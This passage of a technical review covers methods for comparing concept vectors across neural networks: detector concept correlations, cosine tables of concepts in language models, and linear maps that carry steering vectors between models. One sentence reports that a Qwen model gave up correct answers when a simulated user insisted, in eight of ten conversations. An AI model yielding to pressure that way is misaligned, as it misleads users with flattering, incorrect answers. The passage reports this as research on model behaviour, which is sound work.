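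Face concepts gave higher correlations than body parts, and over a wider range of layers. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to the face concepts being simpler, but the two groups were also selected differently. The face concepts all came from a YOLOv5 layer that the first experiment had already matched with layers in the other detectors, so they were known to have counterparts. The body parts came from three different YOLOv5 layers. In everyday photos, the vectors for hair, neck and the two parts of the face may also have responded largely to the presence of a clearly visible face. All four correlations could then be high even if the detectors differed in how they separated hair from the face.

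### How strong the evidence is

The experiments provide good evidence that three detectors with different designs, trained on the same photos, all contain directions that mark similar parts of a face. They provide weaker evidence for the broader conclusion of Mikriukov and colleagues that networks learn similar concepts regardless of architecture.

The probe images for the supervised measure came from YOLOv5, so a concept that SSD and Faster R-CNN represent but YOLOv5 does not could never enter the comparison. The unsupervised measure avoids this because it extracts concepts from each detector separately. The concept names also add uncertainty to both experiments, since a person looked at patches and decided that they showed "legs" or "head". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that such judgements are open to confirmation bias, and people may be too confident that a vector captures the concept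 they had in mind.

Shared training data could also explain much of the similarity, since all three detectors learned to find people from the same photos and labels. Detectors trained on different collections might agree less, and that is the case that matters for finding bias in a dataset. Testing this would require training one architecture on two collections, with several runs on each to measure how much runs on the same data differ.

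The study also has no baseline for how much agreement to expect by chance. The simplest baseline for correlations would compare random vectors, but their correlations can be positive or negative and may average out to zero. A stricter baseline would shuffle the labels of the probe images, in the same way for both networks, and compute new concept vectors. The shuffled labels could still happen to correlate with a property of the shared images, such as brightness, and the two vectors' scores would then agree even though the vectors represent no real concept. Another baseline is the correlation between "head" in one network and "legs" in the other. If it is almost as high as the correlation between the two "head" vectors, that agreement reflects the presence of people rather than heads specifically.

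For masks, chance agreement depends on size. If two masks cover shares p and q of an image and are otherwise unrelated, their overlap is about

$$\frac{pq}{p + q - pq}.$$

Two masks that each cover 70 percent of an image would overlap at about 0.54 by chance, and two that each cover 20 percent at only 0.11. An overlap of 0.61 for "background" may therefore be less impressive than 0.49 for "hair". Portraits also raise the overlap between masks for the same concept, because hair is usually near the top and the neck near the bottom. A researcher could measure this effect by comparing one network's "neck" mask with the other network's "neck" mask for a different photo. Only overlap beyond that level would show that the networks respond to the same details. In the tables for CelebA, the overlaps between different concepts are a partial baseline, and most are well below the overlaps between matching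 concepts.

Mikriukov and colleagues present the supervised results as coloured charts without numbers or error estimates. With 200 photos, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05 from the choice of photos alone, and noise in the concept vectors adds to this. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the large patterns on the charts, but it could explain small differences between neighbouring layers.

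They also did not compute CKA or any other similarity index for the same layers, so we don't know whether the two measures show anything that an index would miss, or whether an index would also have shown the effect of depth and the two groups in MobileNetV3. The layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues would be a natural way to find out. The strongest evidence for using concept scores would be a pair of networks with a high CKA whose scores correlate strongly for one concept and weakly for another.

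Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The results depend on the quality of the data, and someone still has to check the concept vectors by eye. The masks depend on the threshold and on the resolution of each layer. For example, if one layer divides the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and another into squares of 64 by 64, a concept that fills one square in each gives masks of 1,024 and 4,096 pixels. Before any smoothing, their overlap is at most 0.25, even if both masks are in the right place. Choosing a separate scale for each pair of layers could reduce this effect, but results for different pairs would no longer be comparable. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest comparing the maps directly, without turning them into masks, which would at least remove the threshold.

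### Transformers and language models

All the networks in these experiments were convolutional. The paper and the September 2023 slides by Mikriukov and colleagues both list transformers as future work. No title in Mikriukov's publication list, which continues into 2026, describes applying the two measures to transformers.

Researchers could also make this comparison between image transformers. An image transformer divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each. Averaging these vectors gives one activation per image, which is enough for the supervised measure. For masks, the researcher can arrange the patch vectors back into a grid, as *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* does for ViT, SWIN and DETR. The grid is harder to interpret than in a convolutional network, because a transformer can move information between distant patches in any layer. The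 vector for a patch of sky may contain information about a car elsewhere in the picture, so two networks could represent the same concept and still produce different masks. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025) compares image transformers concept by concept, but with a different method.

A measure similar to the supervised one already exists for language models, using words instead of images as the shared inputs. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) computes vectors for 28 properties of meaning in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. It projects the embeddings of 301 words onto these vectors and correlates the results with people's ratings of the same words. The ratings provide a reference that the detector experiments lack. If two models' scores for a property agree with each other but not with the ratings, both models' vectors may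 represent something other than the intended property.

Researchers can also compare language models through their output, another shared space. *From Stories to Features* lists the 20 words that each model's vector for a concept makes most likely. For the same concept in different models, the lists had an average overlap of only 0.028, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. The overlap for different concepts was 0.001, so agreement was well above chance but very small. For "international agreements", the Qwen model's list included "mutual" and "jointly", while the Gemma model's had "collaboration" and "cooperation". Word fragments and words from other languages also reduced the overlap. Restricting the lists to English content words and counting different forms of a word as the same raised it only to 0.055.

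## Comparing the relations among concept vectors

Researchers can also compare the relations among concepts in two networks. They compute vectors for the same set of concepts in both networks, take the cosine between every pair of vectors within each network, and correlate the two tables of cosines. This is representational similarity analysis with concepts in place of inputs. Because each cosine is between vectors from the same network, the two networks can have different axes and widths. The comparison requires only the vectors and their names, so researchers don't have to run the same images through both networks, as they do when correlating concept scores.

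### Three concepts in three networks

Suppose networks A and C have two units each and network B has three. The table shows each network's vectors for three concepts, followed by the cosines between those vectors.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (1, 0) | (2, 2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Torso | (4, 3) | (2, 11, 10) | (0, 1) |
| Legs | (0, 1) | (−2, 1, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Cosine of head and torso | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
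| Cosine of torso and legs | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cosine of head and legs | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Network B's concept vectors are network A's, rotated and tripled in length, so the cosines between concept vectors are identical in the two networks even though the vectors themselves look unrelated. Networks A and C have the same vector for "head", but their cosines correlate at −0.5. "Torso" is closer to "head" in A and closer to "legs" in C.

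Rotating or uniformly rescaling a feature space does not change the cosines between its concept vectors, and neither does shifting it if the vectors are differences of means. Stretching one axis can change them. If network A's second unit responded three times as strongly, the three cosines would be 0.41, 0.91 and 0, and "torso" would now be closer to "legs". The next layer could undo this stretch, so two networks with different cosines may still compute the same function.

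M concepts give M(M − 1)/2 pairwise cosines. With three concepts there are only three cosines, and two unrelated tables have a one in six chance of ranking them in the same order. Larger sets make such coincidences unlikely, but the cosines are not independent, because each concept contributes to M − 1 of them. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, points out that standard significance tests are therefore invalid. A researcher can instead shuffle the concept names in one table many times and see how high the correlation between the tables gets by chance.

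### Net2Vec's concept tables

The method seems to go back to Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*. They trained a vector with one weight per channel for each concept, either to mark the concept's pixels (segmentation) or to tell whether an image contained it (classification). If the rows of W are one network's concept vectors, scaled to length 1, then WWᵀ is its table of cosines. Fong and Vedaldi measured the squared distance between two tables instead of correlating them:

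$$D(A,B) = \lVert W_A W_A^{\top} - W_B W_B^{\top} \rVert^2 .$$

Adding up the squared differences in a single row gives a distance for that concept. The distance is stricter than a correlation because it is zero only when the cosines are equal in both networks. If every cosine between different concepts were half as large in B as in A, the correlation would be 1 but the distance would not be 0. Noise in B's vectors could shrink the cosines in this way, because independent noise pulls them towards zero.

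Fong and Vedaldi compared 24 tables for 501 concepts. Eleven image networks supplied two tables each, one from vectors trained for classification and one from vectors trained for segmentation. The other two tables came from WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings, and from the Word2Vec word vectors, neither of which processes images. Two networks, one that had learned from tracking objects and one that had learned from sound, had classification tables quite unlike the others. Tables from classification vectors were closer to WordNet and Word2Vec than those from segmentation vectors. The study used only one trained copy of each network, so the distances between tables do not show how much two training runs of the same network would differ.

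The table also depends on how the researcher trains the vectors. In AlexNet, the nearest concepts to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) with segmentation vectors, but "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) with classification vectors. A likely reason is that photos of muzzles and paws are usually photos of dogs, so a classifier for whole images learns much the same thing for all three. A segmentation classifier has to distinguish the muzzle from the rest of the dog.

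### Two million stories

The largest study of this kind is *From Stories to Features*, which covers 1,036 concepts related to AI safety and alignment. It pairs each concept with an antagonist, such as honesty with deception. According to the paper, a concept's name alone does not determine its vector's direction. A vector for "calm" computed against the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, would largely represent pleasantness, whereas one computed against "anxious" represents the contrast between calm and anxiety. Giving each concept its own antagonist also avoids the artificial similarity that arises when different concepts share negative examples.

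For each pair, a person wrote a short description of the contrast. A language model then invented a situation and wrote two stories about it, one for each pole, with the same characters. Five languages, ten genres, ten situations and two story-writing models gave 1,000 stories per pole, or 2,072,000 in total, which cost about $500.

The six models given the stories were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b. The researchers averaged the residual stream over all tokens after the first 50, then subtracted one pole's mean from the other's at every layer.

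Vectors from 8 stories per pole were unstable, but with 128 stories, independent estimates agreed at a cosine above 0.9 and the median AUROC reached 0.985 to 0.997. When the researchers split the full 1,000 stories into halves, the vectors from the two halves had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. The earlier formula for split-half agreement, applied to the 128-story results, predicts only about 0.98. The difference probably arises because the two stories about each situation stayed in the same half, so whatever those stories shared cancelled. Sampling noise in the final vectors is therefore too small to affect the tables much.

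### How closely the tables agree

The researchers compared the instruction-trained versions of the three models at matching relative depths in the middle third of their layers. Each table has 536,130 cosines, one for each pair of concepts. Because a high overall correlation could hide concepts whose neighbours differ between models, they also compared the tables row by row. A concept's row, or *similarity profile*, lists its cosines with the other 1,035 concepts. The Spearman correlation between a concept's profiles in two models, averaged over the three pairs of models, had a median of 0.987 across concepts and was at least 0.967 for nine concepts in ten.

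Procedural concepts agreed least, with 0.868 for "exact closed-form solution" and 0.896 for "working backward from the goal". "Active listening" and "setting boundaries" exceeded 0.994. The vectors for these two procedural concepts were also among those that changed most within a single model when the stories were presented differently, for example as a user's message instead of an assistant's reply. These vectors may partly represent how a text presents its content, and that part could also vary more between models.

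The researchers then looked for the main directions, or *modes*, along which each model's concept vectors vary. A concept's loading on a mode measures how far its vector points in that direction. For the six largest modes, the loadings correlated between models at 0.93 to 0.99. The largest mode accounts for 23 to 25 percent of the variation and runs from positive concepts, such as earning trust, to negative ones, such as exploitation. Others concern order, authenticity and admitting uncertainty.

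The matching modes are not independent evidence, however, because the loadings follow from the table. If V has one row for each concept vector, scaled to length 1, its singular value decomposition V = USRᵀ gives

$$VV^{\top} = US^{2}U^{\top},$$

and the loadings are the columns of US. Two models with nearly identical tables will normally have nearly identical large modes.

The large modes also dominate the table. A mode with a share p of the variation contributes to the sum of squared cosines in proportion to p². In Llama, the six modes have 61 percent of the variation, but we calculate from their individual shares that they account for at least 85 percent of that sum. CKA has a similar weakness because it gives extra weight to large principal components. Two models could therefore agree closely on which concepts are positive, orderly or authentic and still differ in finer relations. Removing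 the six modes from every vector and correlating the tables again would test whether they do.

### Similar relations, different words

The words that the vectors promote are much less consistent across models, with an average overlap of only 0.028. A concept's overlap is also nearly uncorrelated with how well its similarity profile matches across models (−0.06). For "instant gratification", the promoted words include "hurry" in Qwen, "immediate" in Llama and "cepat", Indonesian for "fast", in Gemma.

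The researchers conclude that the models are more alike in how their concepts relate to each other than in the words they use to express them. But comparing vectors by the words they promote is crude, because the method applies a model's final output matrix to a vector from the middle of the network and skips all the layers in between. The models also divide text into tokens differently.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found that a vector can detect a mathematical concept well and still do little to promote its name. In two models, the median cosine between a concept's vector and the direction that most strongly promotes its name was only 0.01 to 0.02. For emotions, the cosine averaged 0.06 to 0.09. The small overlap in words is therefore weak evidence against a shared geometry.

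### Would word counts give the same table?

A more serious objection is that the vectors for all the models come from the same stories. If stories about honesty and stories about transparency use similar words, any method that responds to words will give the two concepts similar vectors. Three models could then have similar tables because of the stories, regardless of what else the models represent.

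The stories for a concept's two poles use different words. For example, "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. To measure this difference, the researchers represented each English story by TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those found in few texts. For each concept, they then computed the difference between the mean vectors of the two poles. These difference vectors separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.986, or 0.984 when common words such as "the" were left out. They did worse on pairs such as egoism and altruism (0.719), whose stories use similar words.

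The obvious control is to compute the cosines between these word-count vectors and correlate the resulting table with the models' tables. *From Stories to Features* does not do this, although the word-count vectors already exist for all 1,036 concepts.

We can't infer the result from the high AUROC. Suppose "sorry" is the only word that distinguishes stories about admitting errors from their opposites, and "regret" is the only one that distinguishes stories about remorse. Word counts separate both pairs perfectly, but the two word-count vectors have a cosine of 0. A language model would probably give the two concepts similar vectors, so a fair control should also include a method that recognises related words.

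One such method averages static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. *World Properties without World Models* used this method to identify which of twelve emotions a story was about, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. The AUROC was 0.75 to 0.80 when the method used only the vector for the emotion's name and had no stories to learn from. The stories never named the emotion, but they still contained words that usually surround its name.

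Gangloff comes closest to running the missing control. For 201 mathematical concepts, Gangloff computed vectors from the activations of four language models and from TF-IDF word counts of the same texts. The word counts were compressed so that texts on the same subject are similar even if they share no words. The word-count vectors separated the concepts better, with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for the language models' vectors. Gangloff then compared the vectors with a graph that links two mathematical structures if every example of one is also an example of the other. For example, it links groups to monoids because every group is a monoid. For both kinds of vector, similarity fell with distance in the graph. After Gangloff removed the part of the similarity between the models' vectors that was predictable from word counts, the remaining similarity no longer fell with distance.

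This suggests that word counts could also explain much of the agreement between models, but Gangloff compared each model with the graph, not with another model. Gangloff's vectors also came from only the last token of each text and were much less accurate than those in *From Stories to Features*, so word counts may account for them more easily.

Neither kind of vector showed which of two structures includes the other. A table of cosines could not show this, because the cosine between "group" and "monoid" is the same in both orders. The models do represent something close to inclusion, since a classifier trained on their activations could determine whether a statement such as "x is an abelian group" was true, even when x was a non-abelian group.

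### Removing what the stories explain

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same problem for CKA. Similar inputs tend to have similar activations even in untrained networks, so two random networks can appear alike. Adjusting for input similarity lowered the score between two random ResNets to 0.43, well below the adjusted score between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version.

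For concept tables, a partial correlation could make a similar adjustment. Let r_AB be the correlation between the tables of models A and B, and let r_AW and r_BW be their correlations with the word-count table. The agreement that remains after removing what word counts predict is

$$r_{AB \mid W} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AW}\,r_{BW}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AW}^2)(1 - r_{BW}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the models' tables correlate at 0.98. If each correlates with the word-count table at 0.90, the remaining agreement is 0.89. At 0.98 it falls to 0.49, and at 0.99 to about zero. The missing control could therefore change the conclusion. A remaining agreement of zero would mean that the tables provide no evidence that the models do more than count words. It would not prove that the models only count words, since stories about related concepts naturally use related words.

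### Masked words and unseen languages

*From Stories to Features* partly answers this objection. For ten concept pairs in Qwen3-8B, the researchers replaced the 30 words most typical of each pole with neutral nouns such as "thing" or "place" throughout the English stories, then recomputed the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The other two were lower, at 0.91 for "universalism" and 0.78 for "utilitarian push". Replacing 60 other words instead left every cosine at 0.98 or higher.

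Most of these vectors therefore do not depend on a few telltale words. They could still depend on the other words in the stories, and the study does not report how well word counts separate the masked stories. It also covers only ten vectors in one model, so it cannot show whether the tables of different models would still agree after masking.

The tests on unseen languages are stronger evidence against this objection. Vectors computed without any stories in one of the five languages still separated the poles in that language with a median AUROC of 0.997 to 0.999. Word counts could hardly do this for Mandarin or Russian, which share almost no written words with the other languages. The vectors must therefore capture something that carries over in translation. That could still be associations between words, since the Russian word for "sorry", like the English one, tends to appear in stories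 about admitting errors.

### Different stories and different models

Using different stories for each model would remove another source of agreement. Two language models each wrote half of the existing stories, so a researcher could compute Qwen's vectors from one half and Llama's from the other, then correlate the tables. Within one model, vectors from the two halves had a median cosine of about 0.87, so changing the writer affected the vectors more than changing the language or genre did. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* uses a similar design for emotions, with two models that each read stories written by both, but it has only nine stories per emotion, so its vectors may be noisy.

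Changing how the vectors are computed can alter the table more than changing the model. Jeong compared tables for 21 emotions in twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same passages for every model. Among the instruction-trained models of five families, the tables correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. But when Jeong computed a model's vectors once from text it was given and once from text it generated, the two tables correlated at only 0.09 for Mistral 7B and 0.36 for Llama 3.1 8B.

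*From Stories to Features* suggests that one of its three models can stand in for the others on broad questions about which concepts are neighbours. This is reasonable for those three, but they are all transformers with 8 to 9 billion parameters and probably learned from much of the same public text, which could itself produce similar tables. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that patterns of word co-occurrence shape the representations of models with different designs, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces hierarchies of concepts to the same patterns. Shang and colleagues rotate one model's feature space onto another's and then compare the differences between concepts. They report an average cosine of 0.91 between language models but only 0.49 between vision and language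 models.

Jeong's results also suggest that agreement weakens as models become less alike. The lowest correlation among the five families, 0.74, was between models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the highest, 0.92, was between two generations of Llama. The base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated at only about 0.2 with every other model, including its own instruction-trained version. Its activations for unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine of 0.997, so they pointed in nearly the same direction. Jeong therefore treats its table as unreliable rather than as evidence that the model represents emotions differently.

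Similar tables do not imply similar behaviour either. The emotion tables of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B correlated at 0.81, about average for the five families. But when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen abandoned its correct answer in eight of ten conversations, and Llama did so in two.

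## Aligning two feature spaces and carrying concept vectors across

Correlating concept scores and comparing tables of cosines both avoid having to match the axes of two networks. A third approach is to match them. The researcher runs the same inputs through both networks, fits a map that predicts each activation x′ in the second network from the activation x in the first, and uses the map to carry concept vectors across. The researcher can then compare a carried vector with the second network's own vector for the concept, or use it there directly. The map is usually a matrix A and a constant shift b that minimise

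$$\sum_i \lVert A x_i + b - x'_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_F^2 .$$

The λ term keeps the entries of A small. The method is called ridge regression when this term is included and ordinary least squares when it is left out. Fitting the map requires no concept labels.

### Two rules for carrying a vector

Suppose the map is exact, so that x′ = Ax + b, and A is invertible. A difference of means is then multiplied by A, because the shift b cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. A classifier's weights w follow a different rule, because the carried classifier should give every input the same score as before. Substituting x = A⁻¹(x′ − b) gives

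$$w \cdot x + c = w \cdot A^{-1}(x' - b) + c = (A^{-\top} w)\cdot x' + \text{constant},$$

so the new weights are the inverse transpose of A times the old ones, as in Lee and Kondor's theorem. The two rules give parallel results for every vector only if A is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform rescaling.

In the earlier example of striped photos with varying brightness, the difference of means was (2, 0) and the SVM's direction was (1, −1). Suppose a second network has the same two units, but its second unit responds three times as strongly. The difference of means stays at (2, 0), while the SVM's direction becomes (1, −1/3), which still separates the striped photos from the plain ones perfectly. Multiplying the original SVM direction by A would instead give (1, −3) and lower the AUROC from 1 to 0.67.

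If the networks differ in width, A has no inverse. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) therefore fit a separate map in each direction. To carry a concept vector across, they multiply it by the forward map if it is a difference of means, and by the transpose of the reverse map if it is a classifier's weight vector. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) had already used the same two rules for sparse autoencoders, which have separate vectors for detecting a feature and for writing it back into the activations.

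Classifiers and differences of means need different transfer rules, and using the wrong one can ruin a transfer. Sadeghi and Becker carried vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B in all six ordered pairs, for a total of twelve transfers. Classifiers carried into Gemma kept 86 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own classifiers with the correct rule, but only −10 to 17 percent with the rule for differences of means. Differences of means carried out of Gemma had 62 to 81 percent of the steering effect of the target model's own vectors with the correct rule, and almost none with the rule for classifiers. The choice of rule mattered less for transfers between Llama and Qwen.

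### What a flexible map proves

The more flexible a map is, the less researchers can learn about the two networks from its success. A linear map can usually fit even unrelated activations perfectly when there are no more inputs than units, so researchers have to test it on inputs they did not use for fitting. But flexibility can raise the score even on new inputs. Shang and colleagues generated pairs of artificial feature spaces with a known amount of agreement. When the true agreement was 0.5, a rotation gave 0.50 and an unrestricted linear map gave 0.59. This is probably because a regression shrinks the dimensions it predicts badly, so the dimensions on which the spaces agree dominate the cosine.

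A good linear map shows that the second network's activations can be approximated by weighted sums of the first network's. A good rotation also shows that the distances between inputs are roughly the same in both networks. A nonlinear map could show very little, because it could compute the concept itself. For example, the second network's own layers map an image's pixels nonlinearly to its activations, but this does not mean that the pixels represent "head" the same way the network does.

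The direction of the map matters too. If network A represents stripes and green and network B represents only stripes, a map from A to B can be perfect while one from B to A fails to recover green.

For language models, a rotation seems to carry concept vectors across nearly as well as the best linear map. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) used the model's derivatives, instead of examples, to compute a vector for each word. This vector is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word at the same position or later. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors of 300 other words across 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. To test a carried vector, they added it to the target model's activations and recorded how the probabilities of about 2,500 other words changed. In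 the middle layers, these changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with those caused by the target's own vector. The correlation was 0.85 for the best linear map and at most zero for a rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs.

Part of this agreement comes from the models' output word vectors, since a linear map fitted on those alone reached 0.68. Murphy and Brostow also show that the normalisation steps in these models largely fix the angles between such vectors, because apart from shifts that do not affect the vectors, the next layer can undo only a rotation or uniform rescaling of the residual stream. This makes angles meaningful within each model, but does not explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles.

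### Directions between concepts in 44 encoders

Shang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind, with 25 image transformers and 19 language models. They took their concepts from ImageNet-22K, a large collection of labelled photos, using classes that also appear in a list of common words. For each model, they represented a concept by its *centroid*, the mean activation over the concept's examples. They fitted one rotation per pair of models on 10,000 concepts and tested it on 10,000 others.

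If a_i and b_i are the aligned centroids of concept i in two models, the main measure is

$$\cos(a_i - a_j,\; b_i - b_j),$$

averaged over 10,000 random pairs of concepts. The difference between the centroids for "dog" and "cat" is a difference-of-means concept vector with dogs as the positive examples and cats as the negative ones. The measure therefore shows how well two models' relative concept vectors agree after alignment. Shang and colleagues also computed cos(a_i, b_i), the agreement between the centroids themselves, and repeated both measurements on single images and captions.

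| | Two vision models | Two language models | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions between concept centroids | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Concept centroids themselves | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Directions between single inputs | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Single inputs themselves | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The agreement between directions was close to zero for untrained networks, so the agreement in trained networks comes from training rather than from their design. Vision and language models agree even when the vision model did not learn from captions. On single inputs, Llama3-8B agreed about equally with CLIP, which learned from captions (0.311), and with DINO, which learned from images alone (0.306).

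The test is easier than it may seem. Two concepts drawn at random from thousands are usually very different, such as a dog and a teapot, so the results are weak evidence about finer contrasts such as dog and wolf. Shang and colleagues also split the concepts at random without keeping related ones together, so the rotation may have been fitted on some breeds of dog and tested on others.

### What the means and whitening contribute

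Shang and colleagues conclude that models share the directions between inputs more than the positions of the inputs. The gap between the two depends heavily on how the researchers treat each model's mean activation. They subtract the mean before fitting the rotation, then transform it in the same way as the activations and add it back. The mean affects the position of each centroid, but it cancels when one centroid is subtracted from another.

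Suppose the centred activations in both models have an average squared length L² and an average dot product ρL² for the same input. For two inputs chosen independently, the products between different inputs average to zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i - a_j)\cdot(b_i - b_j)\big] = 2\rho L^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_i - a_j \rVert^2 = 2L^2.$$

The cosine between differences is therefore about ρ, the same as the cosine between the centred points. Adding back the means m_a and m_b changes only the cosine between points, to about

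$$\frac{\rho L^2 + m_a \cdot m_b}{\sqrt{(L^2 + \lVert m_a \rVert^2)(L^2 + \lVert m_b \rVert^2)}}.$$

If the means are perpendicular and each has a squared length of 1.5L², a cosine of 0.91 falls to 0.91/2.5 ≈ 0.36, as large a drop as in the language models. If the means are not added back, points and directions should agree about equally well. The gap between them is therefore weak evidence that directions are special, although concept vectors with a cosine of 0.91 still agree closely.

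The other important step is *whitening*. Before fitting the rotation, Shang and colleagues reduce each model's activations to 500 principal components and rescale them to vary equally in every direction. If two networks differ by any invertible linear map, whitening turns that map into a rotation, because both sets of activations then have identity covariance. The full procedure therefore corrects for stretching as well as rotation. In whitened coordinates, the best rotation makes ρ equal to the mean canonical correlation, so the agreement between directions is close to an SVCCA score computed on held-out inputs.

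Murphy and Brostow's results suggest how much this extra freedom can matter. When they combined their rotation with whitening, the correlation in the middle layers rose from 0.78 to 0.84, nearly as high as with the best linear map.

But whitening can also lower the agreement, because it gives weak directions the same weight as strong ones. Shang and colleagues defend this equal weighting because, without it, a few strong directions can produce a high score even if a concept is missing. When they increased the number of principal components from 20 to 500, the agreement between directions for single inputs fell from 0.69 to 0.45 for vision models and from 0.84 to 0.73 for language models. Comparing the scores with and without whitening would show which effect is larger.

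Whitening also makes the measure sensitive to changes that may be small in the raw activations. After CLIP was fine-tuned on ImageNet for ten epochs, the agreement between its deep-layer directions and those of the original model was only 0.72. A concept vector may therefore need a new map even after an update to the same model.

### From text to image encoders

An early use of such maps was to obtain concept vectors without collecting probe images. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) fitted linear maps from ordinary image encoders to CLIP, which gives a picture and its description similar vectors. They could then use CLIP to turn a phrase such as "in a tree" into a concept vector, map another encoder's image features into CLIP's space, and score them against that vector.

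The maps often explained more than 60 percent of the variance in the target's activations. Image transformers trained without labels sorted photos into 17 broad categories with 85 percent accuracy. For 28 visual attributes, the text vectors had an average AUROC of 0.8 on images encoded by a ResNet-50. But most encoders did little better than chance at recognising digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the encoders do not represent what distinguishes one digit from another. Another possible reason is that the maps were fitted on ImageNet photos, few of which contain useful information about digits.

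Carrying the text vectors from CLIP into the other encoders worked less well than carrying the images into CLIP. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that this is because CLIP has fewer dimensions. A second possible explanation is that a text vector used to score images acts like a classifier's weights, so multiplying it by the forward map applies the wrong transformation rule.

### Early transfers between language models

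Chen and colleagues fitted linear maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. After mapping, a classifier from Pythia-70m was about as accurate on Pythia-160m's activations as one trained on the larger model. They also took vectors that make a model answer in another language and mapped them between two sizes of Gemma 2. The mapped vectors worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with generally better results for more common languages.

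*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map to the models' output word vectors, so it needs no activations. Vectors carried from smaller versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version had effects similar to those of the originals in most cases. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also moves steering vectors from small models to large ones, but its formula adds the map's constant shift to the carried vector. That shift should cancel when the vector is a difference of means. A large shift could make vectors for unrelated concepts point in much the same direction.

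Success rates for carried vectors are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal that covered all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Carried vectors had a success rate of 71.0 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for the target's own vectors and 65.7 percent for the baseline. The advantage of the carried vectors was not statistically significant. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which Syed carried a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The direction changed the targets' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.

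### The data behind the map

Armstrong and colleagues trace many such failures to the texts used to fit the map. They tested 110 ordered pairs of 11 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One of their concept vectors represents the correctness of an answer. It is the difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers, averaged over 50 questions, and it picks the answer with the highest score. Another is a difference of means for positive and negative film reviews. For correctness, they measured

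$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0},$$

where E₀ is the target's accuracy without a concept vector, E_own its accuracy with its own vector and E_carried its accuracy with the carried one. The table shows recovery on ARC, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and plain accuracy for sentiment. The targets' own sentiment vectors were 89.5 percent accurate.

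| Vector and map | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried, map from ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Carried, map from ordinary questions and unlabelled task texts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Carried, map from maths problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Random vector, carried by the first map | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

A steering direction followed the same pattern, and random directions had almost no effect on the behaviour it controls. The first map failed on ARC even though its data included 600 ARC questions. Those texts contained only the question, while the correctness vector is applied to a question followed by an answer. The texts used to fit a map therefore have to resemble the inputs the concept vector is applied to, not just share their subject.

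The mathematics of ridge regression explains why. Let e_k be the sum of squares of the fitting data along the source's k-th principal component, after centring, and δ_k the part of the concept vector along it. If the relation between the two models is linear, the fitted map passes on only a share e_k/(e_k + λ) of δ_k. A component with e_k = 9λ keeps 90 percent, and one along which the fitting data never vary keeps nothing. Armstrong and colleagues define the *coverage* of a vector as the length of what remains divided by the original length:

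$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k \left(\frac{e_k}{e_k + \lambda}\right)^2 \delta_k^2}{\sum_k \delta_k^2}}.$$

Coverage can be computed before the transfer, without labels from the target. Across all runs, its Spearman correlation with recovery was about 0.7 for correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. But among runs that used the same map data, coverage did not predict which pairs of models would transfer best.

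Carrying a vector across is most useful when labels for the target model are scarce. With 10 unlabelled reviews added to the map's data, a carried sentiment vector was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built in the target from 10 labelled reviews. With 256 reviews, the vector built in the target was slightly better.

### What a successful transfer shows

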